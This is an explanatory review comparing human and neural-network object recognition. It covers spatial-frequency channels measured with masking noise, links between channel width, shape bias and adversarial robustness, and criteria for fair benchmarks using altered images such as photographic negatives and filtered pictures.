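Young and Smithson's letters had 1.57 strokes per degree, which gives a channel frequency of 10 × 0.157^(2/3), or 2.91 cycles per degree. If the letters were eight times as large, the stroke frequency would fall to an eighth but the channel frequency only to a quarter. The channel would then lie at 5.8 cycles per letter instead of 2.9, so people use finer detail relative to letter size when letters are large. An earlier conference abstract, *Letter identification is not scale invariant!* (1997), reports the same two-thirds power for several typefaces and Chinese characters, at sizes from 0.07 to 10 degrees.

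Researchers disagree about how fixed the channel is. Majaj and colleagues found that people kept using the same channel even when noise filled it and other frequencies were clean. Oruc and Landy argue against fixed channels in *Letter identification*. According to Young and Smithson, that study found that people can switch channels if the noise is strong enough, though not always to the best alternative. Young and Smithson's own results also suggest some flexibility. When they distorted letters as defects of the eye do, noise did the most harm at lower frequencies than before, and the loss of image quality alone did not predict this shift.

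### One test for people and networks

Photographs contain objects of many sizes and textures, so Subramanian and colleagues expected people to use a wider band for them than for letters. They tested this with photographs from the 16 everyday categories that Geirhos and colleagues had used. The procedure had four steps:

1. They converted each picture to grey, at 224 by 224 pixels, and reduced its contrast to 20 per cent of the original. This left room to add strong noise without pushing pixels past black or white.
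2. They added random noise confined to one of seven one-octave bands, centred on 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. The noise had one of four strengths, with standard deviations of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16. Some pictures had no noise.
3. The person or network chose one of the 16 categories.
4. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50 per cent.

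The noise had the same total power in every band. Vida and Maurer's noise did too, which made their high-frequency results harder to interpret. But photographs have roughly equal power in every octave if the inverse-square law holds, so the noise here was about equally strong relative to the picture in each band.

Fourteen people took part online. Each judged 1,100 pictures, the first 50 for practice, with no time limit, whereas people in the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. Each person saw about 31 pictures for each combination of band and strength. At 50 per cent correct, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the individual thresholds are rough. For their main result, the researchers averaged the results of all 14 people because they found very little difference between individuals.

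The study began with 88 trained networks and dropped 12 that scored below 50 per cent even without noise. The remaining 76 included CNNs, vision transformers, self-supervised networks and adversarially trained ones, many of them from the model-vs-human benchmark.

### From thresholds to a curve

A band matters most if even weak noise in it spoils recognition. Subramanian and colleagues therefore turned each threshold into a sensitivity score from 0 to 4. The following figures, made up for illustration, show an observer who scores 85 per cent without noise:

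| Noise band | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 | Threshold | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 cycles per image | 85% | 84% | 82% | 78% | above 0.16 | 0 |
| 14 cycles per image | 83% | 78% | 68% | 50% | 0.16 | 1 |
| 28 cycles per image | 80% | 70% | 50% | 20% | 0.08 | 2 |

A threshold of 0.04 would score 3 and a threshold of 0.02 would score 4. The researchers then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven scores:

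sensitivity = A × exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here x is the number of the band, from 0 for the band at 1.75 cycles to 6 for the one at 112. The height A, the midpoint μ and the spread σ give the three properties of the channel:

- centre frequency = 1.75 × 2^μ cycles per image;
- bandwidth = 2σ√(ln 4) octaves, the distance between the two points where the curve is half its full height;
- peak noise sensitivity = 2^(A − 4).

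For the averaged human data, A was 4.00, μ was 4.50 and σ was 0.42. The human channel is therefore centred on 39.6 cycles per image and is 1.00 octave wide, with a peak sensitivity of 1. Subramanian and colleagues concluded that people recognise objects with the same narrow channel they use for letters and gratings.

The figure of 1.00 octave is less precise than it looks because it depends on a peak that nobody measured. With the human values, the formula gives a sensitivity of 2 at 28 and 56 cycles per image and almost 0 in the other five bands. The curve peaks between those two bands and falls to half its height exactly at each of them, so its width is the one octave that separates them. A curve with a height of 3 and a width of 1.3 octaves would pass through the same two points and still be close to 0 elsewhere. When the researchers fitted a curve to each person's data separately, the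 average width was 1.43 octaves, with a spread of 0.54. This is close to the 1.6 octaves that Majaj and colleagues found for letters. The human channel is certainly narrow, but its width could easily be 1.5 octaves.

The networks' channels were much wider, from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Subramanian and colleagues describe them as two to four times as wide as the human channel, although 5.98 is nearly six times their main human figure. The networks' widths are 1.6 to 4.2 times the average of the individual human fits. Noise at frequencies above and below the human band therefore impaired the networks but barely affected people.

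The widths for individual networks are uncertain. Each threshold could take only five values, so many networks ended up with the same curve. The centres of the noise bands spanned only six octaves, so the greatest widths depend partly on extrapolating the curve. The network with the narrowest channel also differs between the main text and the list of fitted values in the paper's appendix. In both, however, every network's channel is at least twice as wide as the main human figure.

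### Why a network's channel might look wide

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), which reuses the masking test, cautions that the result depends on where accuracy drops below 50 per cent. If one observer scores 85 per cent without noise and another scores 55, noise must lower the first observer's accuracy by 35 percentage points to reach the threshold, but the second's by only 5. The less accurate observer will therefore seem sensitive to noise in more bands, and so seem to have a wider channel.

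Subramanian and colleagues also scored some of the networks relative to each one's own accuracy without noise, and the channels were very similar to those from the original scoring. This suggests that low starting accuracy is not the main reason for the wide channels, but it may still affect comparisons among the networks.

Using the information in a band is also different from being disturbed by noise there. Noise can create patterns that resemble something a network has learned, as may have happened when ResNet-152 classified almost every very noisy picture as a bottle. A network could therefore fail when noise fills a band from which it normally gets little useful information, even though removing that band by filtering would hardly matter. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that filtering and masking give different results even for people, and leave the comparison for later work.

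People can switch to other frequency bands when noise masks the one they are using. This can hide a band's importance in masking experiments, and it could also make the human channel look narrower than it is. Training a network on clean photographs does little to encourage such switching.

### From cycles per image to cycles per face

The human band in this experiment, 28 to 56 cycles per image, is in different units from the band for faces, which makes it look much higher. Its arithmetic midpoint is 42 cycles per image. If a face fills a third of the picture's width, only a third of those cycles fall on the face, which gives 14 cycles per face width. The table gives the same conversion for objects of several sizes.

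| Share of the picture's width | 28 to 56 cycles per image becomes | 42 cycles per image becomes |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 28 to 56 per object | 42 per object |
| A half | 14 to 28 | 21 |
| A third | 9.3 to 18.7 | 14 |
| A quarter | 7 to 14 | 10.5 |

The result agrees well with the masking experiments on faces, which found a peak between 8 and 16 cycles per face width, if the object fills between a quarter and a third of the picture. If the object fills the whole picture, the result is well above that range. Subramanian and colleagues did not separate their pictures by object size, so we cannot tell from their data whether people's best band scales with the object or stays fixed relative to the picture.

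The conversion also limits the claim that people use the same channel for objects as for letters. The two channels have similar widths, but one is centred at 14 cycles per object and the other at 3 cycles per letter. The centres might still match in cycles per degree if the picture spanned about 13 degrees of the viewer's visual field, which would make 39.6 cycles per image equal to 3 cycles per degree. That angle varies among online participants, who sit at different distances from different screens.

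### Shape bias and adversarial robustness

Subramanian and colleagues then tested whether a network's channel predicts other similarities and differences between the network and people. It did predict shape bias, the tendency to follow an object's shape instead of its texture. Networks with narrower channels were more likely to follow shape, and bandwidth alone accounted for 29 per cent of the variance (the spread of the scores around their average). Bandwidth, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51 per cent. That is far more than chance would produce with 76 independent networks, but many of these networks have related designs or training.

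The researchers also measured adversarial robustness, which is a network's accuracy on adversarial examples. A program makes each example by using the network's calculations to find a small change to a picture, within a set limit, that makes a wrong answer more likely.

Ten of the networks in the original collection were versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their amount of adversarial training. Among the versions tested, the three channel properties explained 66 per cent of the variance in robustness. The more robust versions had wider channels, the opposite of what a comparison with people would suggest. Adversarial training made the networks better at resisting attacks but moved their bandwidth further from that of humans.

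The 66 per cent is weaker evidence than the 51 per cent for shape bias, although it is larger. With only ten networks, three unrelated measurements would explain a third of the variance on average by chance. The appendix lists three of the ten as too inaccurate to test, although the main text gives a bandwidth for one of them. If those three are excluded, the average explained by chance rises to half. The separate link between bandwidth and robustness passed a strict statistical test, but it disappeared when the researchers used a weaker, more common attack. They think this attack hardly distinguished between the networks because even a little adversarial training was enough to resist it.

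Part of the widening may also come from the 50 per cent threshold. Adversarial training gradually lowers a network's accuracy on ordinary pictures, so less noise is enough to bring it down to 50 per cent. The channel could then appear to widen even if the network's relative sensitivity to each band stayed the same.

Despite the result for adversarial training, Subramanian and colleagues suggested that narrowing a network's channel to match the human one might make it more robust. People have both a narrow channel and robust vision, and among networks without adversarial training, those with narrower channels tended to be more robust. The researchers said further experiments were needed to determine whether the relationship is causal.

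### Training networks towards the human band

In May 2026, Shao and colleagues tested whether reliance on the human band makes networks robust. They started from networks that earlier work had made more robust by aligning them with human brain activity. These networks were trained to classify pictures and to make their second-to-last layer's responses resemble a person's brain responses to pictures. Seven networks were each aligned with a different area of the visual system, from the primary visual cortex to areas that respond to whole objects. Networks aligned with later areas were more robust. Controls that used random signals, or brain responses to the wrong pictures, did not show this benefit.

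To measure which frequencies each network relied on, Shao and colleagues attacked it and split the resulting changes to the picture into their component frequencies. An attack can change the picture only a little, so it should put most of that change in the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. The share of the change's power in each frequency band therefore indicates how much the network relies on that band.

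The researchers compared these shares with robustness across the seven aligned networks and three controls. They used rank correlation, which compares only the order of the networks. It equals 1 if the order by reliance is the same as the order by robustness, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Four bands had a statistically reliable correlation:

| Band, in cycles per image | Rank correlation with robustness |
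|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human band) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

With ten networks, a correlation of 0.98 means the two rankings match except for about two swaps between neighbours. If reliance on the human band caused the robustness, training a network to rely on that band should make it robust too.

Shao and colleagues scrambled the phases of waves outside a chosen frequency band. For each picture they altered, a program split the picture into waves and kept the strength of every wave. It left the phases inside the band unchanged and randomized those outside it, with a gradual transition, then added the waves back together. When the band covers medium detail, that detail stays in place, but the broad areas of light and dark turn into meaningless clouds and the finest detail into specks. A network can classify the picture only from the intact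 band.

They preferred noise to filtering because a filter only removes the other frequencies from some training pictures and does not train the network to ignore them in the rest. When they tried filtering, it gave them less precise control over which frequencies the networks relied on and did not improve robustness.

The networks were small CNNs (ResNet-18) that learned to classify pictures into 50 categories. Either 30 or 50 per cent of their training pictures had scrambled phases. The researchers trained five copies of each version from different random starting points, then attacked the networks using ordinary pictures.

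Training towards the human band made the networks rely more on that band, as intended, but left them less robust than normal training did. Of the two versions, the one with more scrambled pictures reduced robustness more. Training towards both the human band and the frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image also reduced robustness.

Networks trained towards low frequencies were as robust as normally trained ones or slightly more so, but these gains were small compared with the change in which frequencies the networks relied on. In a closely matched comparison, one of these networks had shifted about twice as far towards low frequencies as the brain-aligned networks, yet it was no more robust than any of them. Another had shifted up to four times as far and was only as robust as one of the brain-aligned networks.

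The researchers also did the reverse, scrambling only the human band. Robustness fell, but it fell further when they scrambled only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles. The human band is therefore of some use to a robust network but not uniquely important, although the networks may have compensated by using other bands.

A common cause would explain why the correlation of 0.98 between reliance on the human band and robustness did not hold when networks were deliberately trained to use that band. Learning from brain activity may change which features a network uses and how it separates categories. If the useful features lie in the human band, reliance on the band will rise along with robustness without causing it. Training with scrambled pictures directs a network to the band but does not determine which features it uses there. Consistent with this explanation, most networks trained with scrambled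 pictures responded no more like the human brain than normally trained ones did, though this comparison used brain scans of only one person.

These results make it much less likely that a network would become robust simply by concentrating on the frequencies people use. Adversarial training had already made networks more robust while widening their channels, and Shao and colleagues found that robustness can fall as networks rely more on the human band. But a network can rely more on one band and still be sensitive to noise in the others, and Shao and colleagues did not repeat the masking test, so they did not show that their networks' channels had narrowed.

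Shao and colleagues also point out that changing the training pictures may not be enough to reproduce how human vision handles spatial frequency. Neighbouring neurons in the brain can respond best to different frequencies, and some of this tuning may come from how the visual system is built instead of from experience. A stricter test of the 2023 suggestion would build narrow tuning into the network, confirm with masking noise that the channel had narrowed, and then measure robustness. Even then, a fixed filter at the front of the network can interfere with the calculations that an attack relies on, making the network look more robust than it is.

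## What a fair test with altered images has to control

The experiments so far suggest six requirements for a benchmark that compares people with networks on altered images:

1. People take the test on the same pictures as the networks.
2. The researchers estimate how much useful information the alteration leaves.
3. People and networks have comparable viewing time and resolution.
4. The researchers restore the contrast of filtered pictures, or measure the effect of losing it.
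5. The answer key is still correct after the alteration.
6. The researchers know how much experience each side has had with such pictures.

### Human scores and remaining information

Van Dyck and Gruber (2020), in *Seeing eye-to-eye?*, met the first requirement. They had 65 people and three CNNs learn seven kinds of monkey, ape and lemur from 15 photographs of each, then classify the same 84 altered photographs. Some were twisted into a whirl and others had a strong red, green or blue tint. ResNet-50 got only 24 per cent of the tinted pictures right. People's median score was 81 per cent, which suggests that the tint had not hidden the animals' markings. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue more generally that claims about an algorithm's success need rigorous comparisons with people on the same task.

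If people do badly too, an ideal observer or a network trained on the altered pictures can show whether enough information was left.

A second network can also reveal clues that the experimenters overlooked. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from outlines with a gap. They expected this to require following the line all the way round, but a network that could only use patches 33 pixels wide got almost 90 per cent right without doing so. Open outlines often had a loose end on a short edge, and none of the distracting lines in the training pictures had edges that short. The ResNet-50 probably didn't depend much on this clue, because it did well on a set of pictures where the patch network failed.

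### Viewing time, resolution and contrast

A network of this kind gives the same answer however long a picture stays on the screen, so no human viewing time exactly matches its conditions. Funke and colleagues recommend choosing a time that suits the behaviour being studied. A fifth of a second suits claims about recognition at a glance. Van Dyck and Gruber let people answer at their own pace, and they note that their human scores include any contribution from the brain's feedback connections. Some of the human advantage in their experiment may therefore come from extra time.

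The resolution available to a person and a network can differ even before a picture reaches the eye. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) points out that some adversarial changes are too small to alter even one brightness level on an ordinary screen. He describes how Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks. Attacks that still fooled these networks also affected people. One such attack gave a cat doglike features, and people who saw it briefly called it a dog. A simpler way to match resolution is to blur the network's input, as Wolff and colleagues did.

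Filtering usually lowers a picture's contrast, which could by itself reduce accuracy. Under the inverse-square law, one octave of a seven-octave image has a seventh of the full image's contrast power, and so about 38 per cent of its contrast (the square root of a seventh). To restore the original contrast, the experimenter multiplies each pixel's deviation from the mean by about 2.6.

The row of four pixels used earlier (0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3) has a standard deviation of 0.3. A high-pass filter leaves deviations of 0.1, which on a mid-grey background gives 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4. Tripling the deviations gives 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and restores the original contrast. But it also makes the fine detail stronger than in the original, and in a real photograph it can push some pixels past black or white. A careful test would therefore include the filtered images both with and without restored contrast, and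 show whether the conclusion depends on which are used.

### The answer key and earlier experience

Hosseini and colleagues note that digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10 objects keep the same labels in a negative, but that this may not hold for ImageNet, which has many closely related classes. For example, ImageNet has a separate class for black swans, which look white in a negative.

Researchers need to separate altered pictures whose correct label has changed from those that are merely hard to recognize. One way is to have some people compare each altered picture with its original and decide whether the label still applies, then test other people on the pictures that pass. Simply dropping every picture that people get wrong wouldn't work, because human accuracy on the rest would be perfect by construction.

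Earlier experience is harder to equalise. Van Dyck and Gruber chose the whirl because neither people nor networks were likely to have seen it before. But their networks had already trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs, which may have included normal versions of the test pictures. Hosseini and colleagues did not tell their participants that some of the signs would be negatives, so their high scores did not come from being warned.

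Funke and colleagues also changed the polarity of their outlines, from black lines on grey to white lines on grey. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.95 per cent to almost chance, even after the researchers adjusted its cutoff between "open" and "closed" to suit the new pictures. The 19 human participants scored 88.4 per cent with black lines and 90.5 per cent with white ones. But they had 48 practice trials with each new line colour and learned after every answer whether they were right, while the network had no training with white lines. The network's drop in accuracy shows that its rule depended on polarity, but the human scores do not show how well people would have done without practice.

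### Retained accuracy

Retained accuracy is the share of above-chance accuracy that remains after an alteration, the counterpart of the share lost that was calculated earlier for negatives:

retained accuracy = (altered − chance) / (normal − chance)

The table applies it to four results with negatives.

| Who | Pictures | Calculation | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | Colour traffic signs | (97.31 − 3.76) / (98.48 − 3.76) | 99% |
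| 8-layer network | Colour traffic signs | (12.66 − 3.76) / (98.54 − 3.76) | 9% |
| 9-layer network | CIFAR-10 objects | (47.88 − 10) / (84.01 − 10) | 51% |
| Galper's viewers | Strangers' faces, studied and tested in negative | (75 − 50) / (97.5 − 50) | 53% |

How well networks appear to compare with people depends heavily on the material. The network looks much worse than people on traffic signs, while the object network looks about equal to Galper's viewers. But Galper's viewers had to remember strangers they had just seen, whereas the networks sorted pictures into familiar classes. Because these tasks are so different, the near match between 51 and 53 per cent is not evidence that networks handle negatives as well as people do.

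The formula also assumes that an observer either knows the answer or guesses blindly. If the observer knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with a chance c of being right, accuracy is k + (1 − k)c. Subtracting c leaves k(1 − c). The factor 1 − c is the same for normal and altered pictures, so it cancels when one score is divided by the other. Retained accuracy is then the share of answers known with normal pictures that the observer still knows with altered ones.

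Viewers may instead find each face more or less familiar, with normally distributed variation, and pick the most familiar one. If so, Galper's viewers would score about 86 per cent on positives and 33 per cent on negatives if they had ten faces to choose from rather than two. Their retained accuracy would fall from 53 to about 30 per cent, although their memory was the same. The 53 per cent is also imprecise, because with only eight viewers in each group, the true figure could be anywhere from about 30 to nearly 80 per cent.

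The share of above-chance accuracy retained is a better measure when people and networks classify the same pictures and choose from the same answers. On the tinted pictures of van Dyck and Gruber, where chance is one in seven, people retained 93 per cent, GoogLeNet 57, AlexNet 38, and ResNet-50 retained 15. Each score comes from 21 pictures, so the order of the networks may be partly luck, but the difference between people and ResNet-50 is far too large to be explained by luck.

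### Performance and competence

A system can fail even a carefully controlled test for more than one reason. Firestone distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does in a particular test. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one that rests on a surface. Their poor hand control had hidden what they knew. Firestone argues that a network's failure may also reflect limits on its performance rather than a lack of competence. He recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or using different materials for each if the same ones would be unfair.

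Ullman and colleagues looked for the smallest recognisable piece of a picture by cropping and shrinking photographs until most people could no longer name the object. The final reduction lowered human accuracy by 71 percentage points but machine accuracy by only 14, so they concluded that people rely on critical features that machines lack. When Funke and colleagues repeated the search with crops that suited a network, the network's probability for the correct answer fell by 99 points in the final step. The network therefore had a sharp limit too, but at different crops from people.

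Filtered images raise the same problem. If an experimenter chooses a frequency band because people rely on it, a network's failure there may only mean that the network relies on another band. A fair test would also include the band where the network performs best.

Firestone's distinction less clearly excuses the networks' failures on negatives. A baby that stares at a floating object already knows that unsupported objects fall, but a network that learns to recognise negatives by training on them has gained new knowledge. Firestone makes a similar leap when he discusses networks that came to prefer shape after training on pictures with misleading textures. Their success shows that a network of that design can learn to rely on shape, not that the original network had already learned to. A better test would train only a new final layer on negatives and keep the network's other weights fixed.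 If the network could then recognise negatives it hadn't been trained on, the earlier layers must have kept the information about the object, and the original failure would lie mainly in how the final layer used it.

Firestone also gives an example of a difference he thinks is real. Kim and colleagues trained nine CNNs to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all stayed at or near chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network had made no clear progress after a million examples. But these networks had at most six layers. Funke and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, trained it further on 28,000 new examples, and got high accuracy on all 23 problems in the same collection, including those that require judging whether shapes are the same.

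Firestone knew of this result and called the method inefficient. Funke and colleagues reply that a person's six examples come after a lifetime of seeing, so the number of examples is not a fair comparison either. Whoever is right about efficiency, it was premature to claim that such networks can't do the task. It would also be premature to generalize from the small networks that failed on negatives in 2017.

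### What a high score can show

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, warn against the opposite mistake of inferring from a network's success that it sees as people do. A digital clock can perfectly predict the time shown on a mechanical one, although they work in entirely different ways. Similarly, a network can predict people's answers, or the activity of their brain cells, by using cues that people ignore. In one experiment, networks learned to classify photographs by a single added pixel that people could hardly see.

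Bowers and colleagues object most strongly to scores that average over many kinds of picture, mainly Brain-Score, which publicly ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. Brain-Score includes the altered pictures that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2021, but combines all the alterations into one result. That average can't show, for example, that networks had matched humans on high-pass pictures but not on low-pass ones. Rankings can also depend heavily on the data. One network ranked in the top ten on one test of predicting activity in the primary visual cortex and outside the top 110 on another.

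They want controlled experiments instead, in which researchers change one property of a picture and observe the effect. Negation and filtering suit such experiments well, as long as researchers report each alteration separately. The argument is therefore a reason to keep using altered images, but more carefully.

Their broader claim that networks explain almost no findings from psychology is harder to assess, because much of the evidence comes from older CNNs. They acknowledge that larger networks handle degraded images better, but add that these networks still make different errors than people do.

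Zhou and Firestone showed people meaningless patterns that networks classify as familiar objects, and asked them to choose from the networks' labels. People agreed with the networks more often than chance. Bowers and colleagues disagree with Firestone about this experiment, and cite later experiments by Dujmović and others as evidence that people and networks do not treat such images alike. Funke and colleagues draw a more limited conclusion from the same work, that the choice of pictures and labels can strongly affect how similar people and machines appear.

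Several researchers published replies alongside the article:

- Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, agree that networks often reach human accuracy by other means. They report that the problem is getting worse as networks grow larger and more accurate, and propose new training data and learning methods.
- Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework for psychology. In their view, networks let researchers study the whole landscape of human cognition without losing sight of individual findings.
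- Slagter (2023) largely sides with Bowers and colleagues. She argues that perception is active and guided from the top down, whereas researchers usually build networks by feeding images to a blank slate.

Slagter's point matters for negatives because a person can use the knowledge that a picture is a negative, while an ordinary image classifier has no input for that information. A test could measure how much this knowledge helps people by warning only some participants.

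In a 2023 review, Wichmann and Geirhos called deep networks valuable scientific tools and promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects.

*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog Error Statistics, discusses a companion paper by Bowers and colleagues. Mayo holds that data support a claim only if the test could have shown it to be false. This principle also applies to claims that models fail, including Jo and Bengio's, since they required their alterations to produce a difference in accuracy.

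In a reply to the post, Bowers sees only a little progress. He welcomes a recent Brain-Score competition for tests that make models fail. But he says conferences have three times rejected MindSet: Vision, a 2025 toolkit for testing networks with psychological experiments, and that one reviewer complained it was unclear how the results would help improve the models. Bowers is describing decisions about his own group's work, so his account is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

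### Should a benchmark demand human failures?

Because people have difficulty recognising faces in photographic negatives, benchmark designers must choose whether to reward a network for recognising them or count its success as a departure from human vision. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) draws the relevant distinction between comparisons that set a standard for human-level accuracy and those that explore which aspects of human perception a machine shares.

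If the aim is a useful tool, there is little reason to require it to fail where people do. A program that searches an archive of film negatives for a missing person should recognise as many faces as it can. The human score is still a useful standard, provided it reflects how well people actually do. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns against "anthropofabulation", his word for scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Treating perfect recognition of negative faces as human-level performance in a benchmark would be an example.

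If a model is meant to represent human vision, matching people's failures matters as much as matching their successes. Bowers makes this argument about Centaur, a model of human behaviour that predicted people's choices better than older models in 159 of 160 experiments. When his group gave it a memory test, it could often repeat 256 digits, whereas people manage about seven. An editor at *Nature* declined to publish the criticism, partly on the grounds that nobody should expect Centaur to match people in extreme situations. Bowers replied that it is not extreme to expect a model of human memory to have a limited memory. A model of human vision that recognised negative faces perfectly would have the same kind of flaw.

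A commenter on Mayo's post suggested that machines more similar to people would be more trustworthy because they would fail in ways people expect. That is plausible when a person supervises the machine, but a person who shares the machine's weaknesses is also less likely to catch its mistakes.

A test needs separate scores for human-level success and human likeness. Accuracy on each kind of altered image is enough to measure human-level success. A low score on negative faces is not enough to show human likeness, because a network that guessed on every negative would also score low. A humanlike network would have to read signs well in photographic negative, struggle with negative faces, improve when the area around the eyes was returned to positive, and lose little accuracy from negation when only fine detail remained.

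Even that pattern would not prove that the network worked like a person. Funke and colleagues describe a network that reproduces a visual illusion in which still pictures of coiled snakes seem to rotate. In people, the illusion depends on blinks or small eye movements, which the network does not have.
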